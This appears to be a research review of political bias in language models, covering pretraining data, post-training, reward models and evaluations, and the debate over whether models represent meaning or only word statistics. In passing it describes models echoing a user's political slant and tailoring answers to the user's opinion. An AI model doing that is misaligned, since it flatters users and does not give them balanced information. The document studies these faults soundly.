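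These correlations mostly show that the data and the models lean in the same direction. They are weaker evidence than they seem that the data explain why topics differ. Support is the left-wing position for four of the policies, such as environmental protection, and the right-wing position for the other four, such as restricting migration. If a dataset and a model both lean left on everything, both will have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, which alone produces a high correlation.

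In an invented example, the data and the model each lean left by either 0.2 or 0.6 on every policy, and the four possible combinations are equally common. The model is then no more likely to lean strongly where the data do, but the correlation is still 0.80. It falls to zero if the left-wing position counts as positive on every policy, so this second coding would better test whether the model leans more on topics where the data lean more. The researchers do report one relevant match, on law and order, which had the weakest stance both in the data and in the models' answers.

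### Training models on partisan text

An experiment can show more directly that training text causes a lean. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They gave the models the Political Compass test before and after. Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text generally moved them right. The largest change came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 on the conservative side of the social axis to 3.03 on the liberal side.

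Most of the other shifts were small. News text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of only 0.64 points on a scale from −10 to +10, so the original lean was hard to remove with a modest amount of new text. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of opinion from the effect of vocabulary, because partisan text contains both.

Feng and colleagues also found that the 14 existing models they tested were further from the centre on social questions (2.97 points on average) than on economic ones (0.87 points). They suggest this is because people discuss social issues more online. Answering habits may also contribute, since Debevc and colleagues found that always picking the same option could put a model more than four points from the centre on the social axis.

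### Base models and their post-trained versions

OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training, but post-training may have strengthened the lean on some topics. The example responses expressed a significantly stronger stance than the prediction data on social welfare, foreign policy, the environment, civil rights, and migration. The preference pairs did so on social welfare, civil rights, and law and order.

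Other comparisons disagree about whether post-training makes models more partisan. Earlier studies, which mostly used questionnaires, found that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models, according to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). But Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked models to react to politicians' posts on X and found that Gemma, Llama and Qwen gave more neutral answers after instruction tuning. Both results can be true if post-training teaches models to stay neutral where possible but also shifts which side they pick when they have to choose.

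Tam makes a similar argument in *The Neutral Mask*. The paper gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Some were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about subjects such as cooking steak. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. For example, it wrote that abortion access should be a right and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model described the arguments on both sides or gave a neutral summary.

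Tam also scored both models' activations with the partisan probe from the earlier work on congressional tweets. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.235. After post-training, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

This narrowing is weaker evidence than the text itself. Tam trained the probe only on the post-trained model, and warns that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as Republican or Democratic. The narrowing may also not be specific to politics. Across the 84 prompts, the post-trained model activated 244 different features from Tam's sparse autoencoder, while the base model activated 706, so the post-trained model's activations were more uniform overall. Measuring the spread along an unrelated direction would show how much of the narrowing is specific to partisanship.

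In a further test, Tam steered both models' activations along individual partisan features. With a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but cuts its connection to the output. "Cuts" is probably too strong, because Tam's earlier experiments reversed some of the post-trained model's stances by steering along the whole partisan direction. At the highest strength, the whole direction moved the partisan score by 12 points, while no single feature moved it by more than 1.5. The post-trained model may just need stronger steering before its output changes.

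Tam also suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from forced-choice tests. These tests do hide neutrality, but a lean also appeared in free text, both in *IssueBench* and in the replayed ChatGPT conversations. Llama 3.1 8B is only one model, and a small one from 2024.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models allow a more direct examination of post-training because they give each answer a number. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and meant to be similar in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences then scored the statements.

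To compare topics, the researchers fitted a regression that included the reward model, the topic, the statement's political side and an adjustment for how the gap between the sides varied by topic. In general, left-leaning statements scored 0.516 points higher than right-leaning ones. The adjustment widened this gap by 0.855 points on climate change, to 1.37. On taxation, it lowered the left's score relative to the right's by 0.641 points, so right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 points higher. The adjustment was statistically significant for only five of the 15 topics. Besides climate change and taxation, these were animal rights, infrastructure and renewable energy, which all had a larger gap in favour of the left.

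The researchers also tested whether style could explain the left-wing lean of the reward models they had trained to prefer true statements to false ones. A feature of the wording, such as the word "not", might have been more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. To check, they used the same data to train a much simpler model that could use only sequences of up to three words. If style were responsible, this model should have shown a similar lean.

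The simple model did so for one of the four datasets, a collection of basic facts written by language models. For the other three, its results had no clear relationship to those of the full reward models, so style probably doesn't explain most of the lean. But this test covers only wording in the truth data. A reward model starts out as a base model, which may already associate "death tax" with Republicans, and the simple model couldn't learn that association from the truth data. The researchers also ran the test only for the models trained on truth, not for the three trained on human preferences.

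The OLMo 3 preference pairs are newer evidence that this stage favours the left. They contain 4.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but this count doesn't compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair leaned left, the pair would add to the imbalance without teaching the model to prefer either party.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

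Developers can also use post-training to reduce a lean. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that treat the two sides differently without stating an opinion, for example by adding more caveats to one side's arguments. They tested for this by asking models for the same kind of text about each subject in 50 opposing pairs, such as socialism and capitalism.

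The training method rewarded Qwen3 14B for answers that a judge placed midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A model could satisfy this judge by hedging or refusing, so the method multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, which was zero for useless answers. On other prompts, it rewarded helpfulness alone. After about 1,000 training prompts, the model's score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 percent for balanced rhetoric and 87.6 percent for helpfulness.

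The helpfulness score, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", averages all answers and doesn't directly compare the two sides. A model that was fully helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other would still score 75 percent. A separate test developed at Anthropic does compare the two sides, so it gives better evidence. The model improved from 82 to 98 percent on that test.

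The main results are averages over all 50 pairs, so they don't show which topics improved most. The definition of balance also depends on the examples, which another language model wrote. If the left-leaning example on immigration were more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint would lean left.

This experiment shows that a little post-training can greatly change how evenly a model treats the parties. The original imbalance may not have come from post-training, though, because later training can correct something a model learned earlier.

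### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scores the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more fully, or echoing the user's slant. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models.

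The models stayed close to neutral on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The test doesn't isolate the effect of partisan terms, because the charged versions change the claims as well as the wording. One contains the phrase "racist border militarization" and another the claim that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI reports results by question slant and type of fault, but not by topic. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses, including the many unrelated to politics, show signs of political bias.

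Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of whether models give equally good help to opposing political sides, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Qwen3 14B later improved on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 66 percent. A Claude model graded the answers, though GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of a sample. The scores are averages over all pairs, so they can't show whether a model was less even-handed on some topics.

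Anthropic's account of its training gives more detail about specific topics. Since early 2024, the company has rewarded Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to provide information without taking sides on controversial topics. Its examples include abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice, but not climate change or health care. If training on this trait worked best for the topics it names, Claude's lean would be uneven across topics even if the base model leaned equally on all of them.

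Anthropic also wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible, and includes this in the standing instructions for its chatbot. That could reduce the wording effect if the model restates a loaded question in neutral terms before answering it. But when Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness, Claude models became more balanced and, to about the same degree, less helpful. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the model acknowledges opposing views much more often than its predecessor did.

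### Which stage best explains the uneven topics

The table compares the leans of the training text, the reward models and finished models. The training-text figures are RefinedWeb's stances, calculated from the published document counts and recoded so that they all measure support for the left-wing position. Each reward-model figure is the gap for the closest topic in the regression.

| Policy area | Training text | Reward models | Finished models |
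|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.59 left | 1.4 left (climate change) | Large Democratic lean |
| Civil rights and gender | 0.52 left | 0.5 left (LGBTQ+ rights) | Large Democratic lean |
| Free markets | 0.49 left | 0.1 right (taxation) | Large Democratic lean on spending and inequality |
| Social welfare | 0.36 left | 0.5 left (health care) | Large Democratic lean |
| Law and order | 0.13 left | 0.5 left (death penalty) | Small on policing, larger on the death penalty |
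| Migration | 0.09 left | 0.3 left | Varies from none to large |

The training text matches the finished models better than the reward models do. It leans strongly left on the first four areas and only slightly left on the last two, where the finished models' leans are also smaller or less consistent. The Pile gives nearly the same figures. The reward models could help explain the strong lean on climate change, but they don't distinguish health care from the death penalty, and on taxation they lean in the opposite direction from the finished models. The comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly and these reward models weren't used to train the finished models in the table.

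The text used for prediction is therefore the best available explanation for the direction of the lean and for the broad differences between topics. Post-training probably explains more of the differences between models than this text does. The four prediction datasets take similar stances, but finished models disagree widely on abortion and policing. That disagreement is easier to explain if developers handled these topics differently from one another, though some of it comes from surveys with few questions.

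The match with the training text doesn't confirm the vocabulary explanation, since the text could have caused the lean through its arguments or through its terms. To separate the two, researchers could replace each set of contested terms in an open dataset, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", with one neutral expression and leave the arguments unchanged. They would then train one small model on the original text and another on the edited version. If the leans on the affected topics were smaller in the second model, the terms would be responsible, and if they stayed the same, the arguments would be.

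## Judging whether models represent meaning or only word statistics

If researchers trained a model on the edited text and its lean shrank, they could attribute the lean to the parties' terms. They would need further steps to conclude that the model only repeats words and has no representation of what the policies are. That conclusion draws on an older dispute over whether a system can learn meaning from text at all.

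### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it can't. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as a relation between form and something outside language:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* is the set of expressions, and *I* is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people want to convey or get done by speaking. *M* contains each pair of an expression and an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to do something to an actual window. Expressions also have a conventional meaning that stays the same in every context, and Bender and Koller hold that this meaning, too, connects language to things outside it.

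A model that learns only by predicting text is trained on expressions but not on the intents behind them. More text doesn't help, because it doesn't include those intents either.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", although it doesn't know what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

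Bender and Koller sent a similar plea about a bear to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. That counts against their prediction that a system trained on text would eventually reveal that it doesn't understand, but not against their definition of meaning, under which a model could give excellent advice without understanding it.

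The argument also applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller exempt training data that contain more than form, such as reading tests that label how two passages relate. Post-training adds people's judgments of a model's answers, and Asghari and Biały argue in *Triangles, Justice, and AI* that this grounds the model in something outside language. These judgments provide little grounding for politics, because a person's preference for one answer about the estate tax gives the model information about what people approve of but not about what the tax does.

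### Meaning as a concept's role

The main reply is that meaning doesn't depend on contact with objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be too small to see, as long as someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered, so the term doesn't get its meaning from typical stamps. On this view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, such as payment and delivery. A model can learn these roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text.

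This view suits political language because a tax, like a postage stamp, is defined more by its role than by its physical features. It also explains why two names for one thing can differ in meaning. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they were different objects. "Estate tax" and "death tax" likewise connect one tax with different ideas. A model that linked both names to heirs, exemptions and revenue, and reasoned correctly from those links, would have much of the concept.

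Piantadosi and Hill add that a model's training data and design can't show which meanings it has, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. If they are right, tracing a model's political lean to partisan training text doesn't show that the model lacks meaning.

Some philosophers think conceptual roles aren't enough for meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even conceptual-role theories need a link to the world, because seeing a cat should lead to the statement "this is a cat", and such statements should lead to action. Others look for the link in the community of speakers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they inherit the name from others who used it, and that models trained on people's writing may inherit references in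 the same way. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in the field agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Maps inside models

Another reply is that models develop internal structures that mirror the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on Llama 2's activations for the names of places and historical figures and recovered rough coordinates and dates, which they regard as basic ingredients of a world model. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar success with spatial relations between objects.

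Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this could come from word associations. A static embedding is a list of numbers for a word, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and it is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static embeddings and compared the results. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation that a probe's predictions account for, where 1 would be perfect.

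| Source of the numbers | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings of the words in a name (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Static embeddings of the particular place or person | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Activations of Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Much of Llama 2's advantage over averaged word embeddings came from putting places in the right country. None of the probes ordered places well within a country, although Llama 2's did best. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't establish that a model represents the world, not that models lack such a representation.

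However, the same results show that word associations contain a lot of information about the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) attributes the map-like structure to how often place names occur together, which depends mostly on the distance between the places. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the static embeddings of RoBERTa, a small model, into 200 clusters. They list 67 clusters of words with clearly related meanings, including one of political names such as Trump, Obama and Putin.

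So "statistics or meaning" is a poor way to divide the possibilities. The political experiments can test more narrowly whether a model responds to what a sentence proposes when the words alone don't reveal it. A model could pass that test and still not grasp meaning as Bender and Koller define it.

### From partisan wording to a lack of meaning

The sceptical inference from politics has three steps:

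1. A model's partisan lean follows partisan vocabulary.
2. The model therefore tracks words and not positions.
3. The model therefore lacks meaning.

The opening claim is only partly established, because nobody has yet shown that models have a stronger partisan lean on topics where opposing sides' vocabularies differ more. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that contested terms shift models' answers, but most shifts didn't change which side a model supported.

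Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't follow that the model tracks only words, because party words carry information about positions. Based on the 2005 congressional counts, a listener who starts with even odds should assign an 85 percent probability to the speaker being a Republican after hearing "death tax" once. If 90 percent of Republicans and 10 percent of Democrats favour repealing the tax, the probability that this speaker favours repeal rises from 50 to 78 percent. A listener who understood American politics would make this inference.

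But the inference is about the speaker's opinion and gives the listener no new reason to favour repeal. A model that changes its own stance may be tailoring its answer to the user's opinion, which is a fault but doesn't show a lack of understanding. To do this, the model needs some way to identify which side the user is on. It could represent the user's position or directly associate "death tax" with arguments for repeal, and the change in stance would be the same either way.

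People's judgments also depend on political cues. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated a 2018 experiment in which ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The original researchers had removed the real party names and randomly added another party's name or none. Adding the Green Party's name made a positive rating 22 percentage points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party's name made the ratings more negative, while the names of two centrist parties had no clear effect.

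Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to two OpenAI models and two Llama models. In a comparable analysis, the Green Party's name made a positive rating from the models 45.6 points more likely, about twice the effect on people, and the centrist parties' names also affected ratings. The size of the difference between models and people is uncertain. The estimate for the models falls to 13.9 points without adjusting for differences between statements, and models answer more consistently than people, which can make an effect look larger in this kind of analysis.

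Using the party's name was often reasonable. For example, the statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could mean almost anything until the reader knows who wrote it. But a party's name is a much more obvious cue than a contested term. The 2002 American survey found almost no difference between "estate tax" and "death tax", so people's sensitivity to party names doesn't show that they would react to contested terms as models do. Giving people and models the same matched questions would settle whether they do.

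In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared how people and models labelled 9,830 news articles. Experts at the media-rating company AllSides had labelled each article left, centre or right. Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of GPT-4o mini, one of them trained on the experts' labels, then labelled the same articles. Chatterjee estimated how much each label depended on whether the article was positive or negative about particular topics.

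The experts and all three models used several of the same cues. More positive coverage of Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved their labels to the right, and more positive coverage of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or health care moved them to the left. The shifts were usually larger for the models without extra training. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, a one-standard-deviation increase in positive sentiment towards Trump moved the experts' labels by 0.043, those of the trained GPT-4o mini by 0.045 and Llama's by 0.106.

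Chatterjee calls these effects causal, but nobody changed the articles, and the analysis doesn't account for which outlet published them. Llama 3.3 also measured the sentiment, so its labels may match those measurements unusually well. Still, the trained model's result suggests that developers can correct a model's overreaction to a cue, and that the overreaction isn't a fixed limit on what models can represent.

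Evidence that a model tracks words doesn't show that it lacks meaning altogether, because it may respond to the wording on one topic and the proposal on another, or give some weight to both. Policy content explained more of the variation in answers than changes in phrasing that kept the meaning the same. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't support the sceptical inference either, because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to partisan wording. By their definition, a model trained only on text would lack meaning even if "death tax" never changed its answer.

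### From stable stances to understanding

Inferring understanding from a stable stance is equally mistaken. In the experiment by Osman and colleagues, the model DictaLM never opposed any political group's posts, and EuroLLM expressed support for every group more often than opposition. The consistency of both models seems to reflect a tendency to agree rather than a political position.

Giving the same answer when a question is paraphrased is slightly better evidence that a model represents meaning. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models each question in three ways. The models largely agreed on some questions, for example that Ukraine is justified in its war with Russia. But every model changed sides on at least one question, and Mistral did so on 11. When a model kept to one side on a question, that answer may simply have dominated its training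 text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that OLMo 3's stances matched the direction of its training text. A model that had only learned to associate "estate tax" with opposition to repeal would give the same answer to any paraphrase that used the term.

A partisan direction in a model's activations doesn't establish understanding either. Barenholtz's comparison suggests adding a probe trained on static embeddings of the same tweets as a control, alongside a classifier trained on word counts. Removing the best-known partisan terms would probably not rule out word statistics. In one of Barenholtz's tests, a model had written stories about characters who felt one of 12 emotions, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. Averaged static embeddings still identified the right emotion in 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8 percent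 for random guessing. Stories about grief share many other words, and a tweet about abortion without "pro-life" or "pro-choice" would similarly contain many other words that one party uses more. Even steering, which shows that the direction affects the output, may work only by making one party's words more likely.

### Judging news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, make the most direct case that models judge by word associations. They gave six models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each was reliable, where it stood politically, and which keywords explained the rating. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against published criteria.

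The models correctly identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites, and two models called about a third of them unreliable. This mistake was more common with right-leaning sites than with left-leaning or centrist ones. The keywords for unreliable sites included "conspiracy", "deep state" and politicians' names, while those for reliable sites included "local news" and "evidence-based". Loru and colleagues suggest that the models associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often occur together in the training text.

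The models did almost as well with only a site's web address as with its homepage. GPT-4o mini's F1 score was 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the homepage, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores were 0.78 and 0.86. Loru and colleagues conclude that models may rely on associations instead of evaluating a site's content. In an essay for Scientific American, one of the researchers made the stronger claim that models correlate where humans judge.

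The evidence doesn't support such a sharp contrast. A media expert could also rate many sites from their addresses by remembering their reputations, and that wouldn't show that the expert couldn't assess an article. The keywords are weak evidence too, since a model produces them as part of its answer and they may not reflect how it reached the rating. "Conspiracy" is also a sensible description of a site that promotes conspiracy theories.

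The comparison with people gives the sceptical case little support. Fifty participants rated Italian news sites by following the same steps as a system built on Gemini. Across the 27 sites that both could assess, the participants' ratings had almost no relation to NewsGuard's, while Gemini's matched on the unreliable sites but not on most of the reliable ones. The participants gave more weight than Gemini to emotional language and writing quality, and less to whether a site disclosed its owners, so if anything they relied more on surface features. An experiment that changed only the partisan wording of a site's claims would test the researchers' explanation directly.

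### Ordering parties without placing them

In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested models on political parties' priorities, using a database in which trained coders had recorded how much of each party's manifesto dealt with each issue. Seven models answered questions about eight Japanese and South Korean parties and ten issues. The main results exclude one issue because its category was misleading.

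When the models had to name which of four parties emphasized an issue most, they were right 58.1 percent of the time. Always naming the same party would have been right at most 22.2 percent of the time. But when they had to place a single party on a four-level scale from "not a priority" to "core priority", they were right only 22.4 percent of the time, below the 37.9 percent they would have gotten by always choosing the lowest level. They usually placed parties too high. When the prompt included the correct levels, accuracy rose to 95.6 percent.

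Attia and Chudziak suggest that models learn the order because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but seldom state what share of a manifesto concerns welfare. This explanation doesn't settle whether models represent the parties' positions or only associate words. A model could pick the right party only because that party's name often appears near "welfare". The poor placements don't show a lack of understanding either. The correct level depended on cut-offs such as 5 and 10 percent of a manifesto, and a well-informed voter who had never counted sentences would probably get many placements wrong. The database also measures how much a party wrote about an issue rather than which side it took.

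### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

Asghari and Biały tested this more directly with a case that models were unlikely to have read about. They described a world of conscious geometric shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape can choose how many angles it has. They asked seven models how to make this world just according to John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Rawls argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off most and positions are open to all on fair terms. Nozick argued that any distribution is just if people acquired and transferred what they have without violating anyone's rights.

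The researchers graded the answers as they would student essays and judged that 9 of 14 applied the right theory to the shapes. The best answers came from QwQ-32B, an experimental reasoning model from Alibaba. Its answer on Rawls first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles, then observed that Rawls would allow triangles to keep their advantage if the council's decisions helped the others. Qwen 2.5 7B did much worse and attributed Rawls's principle about the worst-off to Nozick.

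QwQ's answer is hard to explain as repeated familiar sentences, because it had to identify which shapes were worst off and what would help them. But the prompt named the philosophers, whose names are closely associated with particular vocabularies, so a model could produce much of a passable answer by combining Rawls's usual phrases with the words "triangle" and "council". The scenario may also have been partly familiar, since shapes with more sides have higher status in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884). Two of the small models wrongly assumed that having fewer angles was a disadvantage, as it is in the novel, so they may have relied on remembered text. Asghari and Biały still gave one of them full marks for applying Rawls. With one scenario and no independent graders, the study shows that some models can probably apply a political theory to an unfamiliar case, but not how reliably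 they do it.

### Tests that would separate the accounts

A better test would express one political side's position in words associated with the other, or use words with no political associations. The table shows three ways to do this.

| Test | Prediction if the model has only word associations | Prediction if it represents positions | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new policy with no party vocabulary | No reliable link between the policy and a party | It names the party that informed people would expect | Partly, with Rawls and Nozick |
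| One party's position in the other's words | It follows the words | It follows the position | Partly; the studies above changed words and positions separately |
| Invented terms defined in the prompt | Swapping the definitions changes little | Swapping the definitions changes the answer | Not on party positions in the studies above |

In these tests, researchers should ask the model which party would be more likely to support a proposal, as well as asking for its own position. A model trained to stay neutral might refuse to take a side even if it represents the proposal's meaning accurately.

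Invented policy proposals should be on a subject that the parties haven't argued about. For example, a researcher could compare "The government should charge the owners of lunar mines to support the workers" with "The government should charge the workers of lunar mines to support the owners." The two sentences contain the same words, so their averaged static embeddings are identical, but a reader who knows American politics would expect Democrats to prefer the proposal that helps the workers. Changing who pays also avoids relying on a single word such as "not" to reverse the meaning. A large model might still have learned associations with phrases such as "charge the owners", so the researcher would need many proposals with different subjects and sentence structures.

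A researcher could put one party's position in the other's words, for example by defending the estate tax in conservative language: "The death tax rewards hard work over inherited privilege and keeps taxes low for family businesses." The test would also need an argument for repeal in Democratic language, and versions in which the words and the position match. The model would then classify each text as supporting or opposing the tax. If it made mistakes mainly where the words and position conflict, it would be relying on vocabulary. Asking the model which party the writer belongs to would be a poor test, because an informed reader might reasonably guess that someone who says "death tax" is a Republican with an unusual opinion.

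*Polistemics* (2026) provides a useful control for this test. It uses a language model to rewrite a party's statement, keeping the subject but removing the party's stance, and replaces the party's name with a placeholder. A model that still confidently assigned a stance to such a text would have to be using the subject or the remaining vocabulary. Comparing its answers on these rewrites with its answers on texts that state a clear position would show how much the stated position adds.

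Invented terms give the researcher the most control. A prompt could say, "A velm is a tax on inheritances, and a dorp is a tax on wages. Which party would be more likely to repeal the velm?" A second prompt would swap the two definitions and ask the same question. Both prompts would use the same words, and neither "velm" nor "dorp" has a political history. To change its answer correctly, a model has to connect the invented word with its definition and then work out what repeal would do. Attia and Chudziak's models used facts from the prompt very accurately, but they may only have had to copy the right label, whereas these prompts wouldn't contain the answer.

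A model could fail this test only because it is bad at following definitions, so the researcher should include the same kind of question about a nonpolitical subject, for example by defining a velm as a lemon and a dorp as a banana and asking which is more sour. People should also take all the tests. If informed readers also confuse a conservative-sounding defence of the estate tax with a call for repeal, the same mistake by a model is weak evidence about whether it represents meaning.
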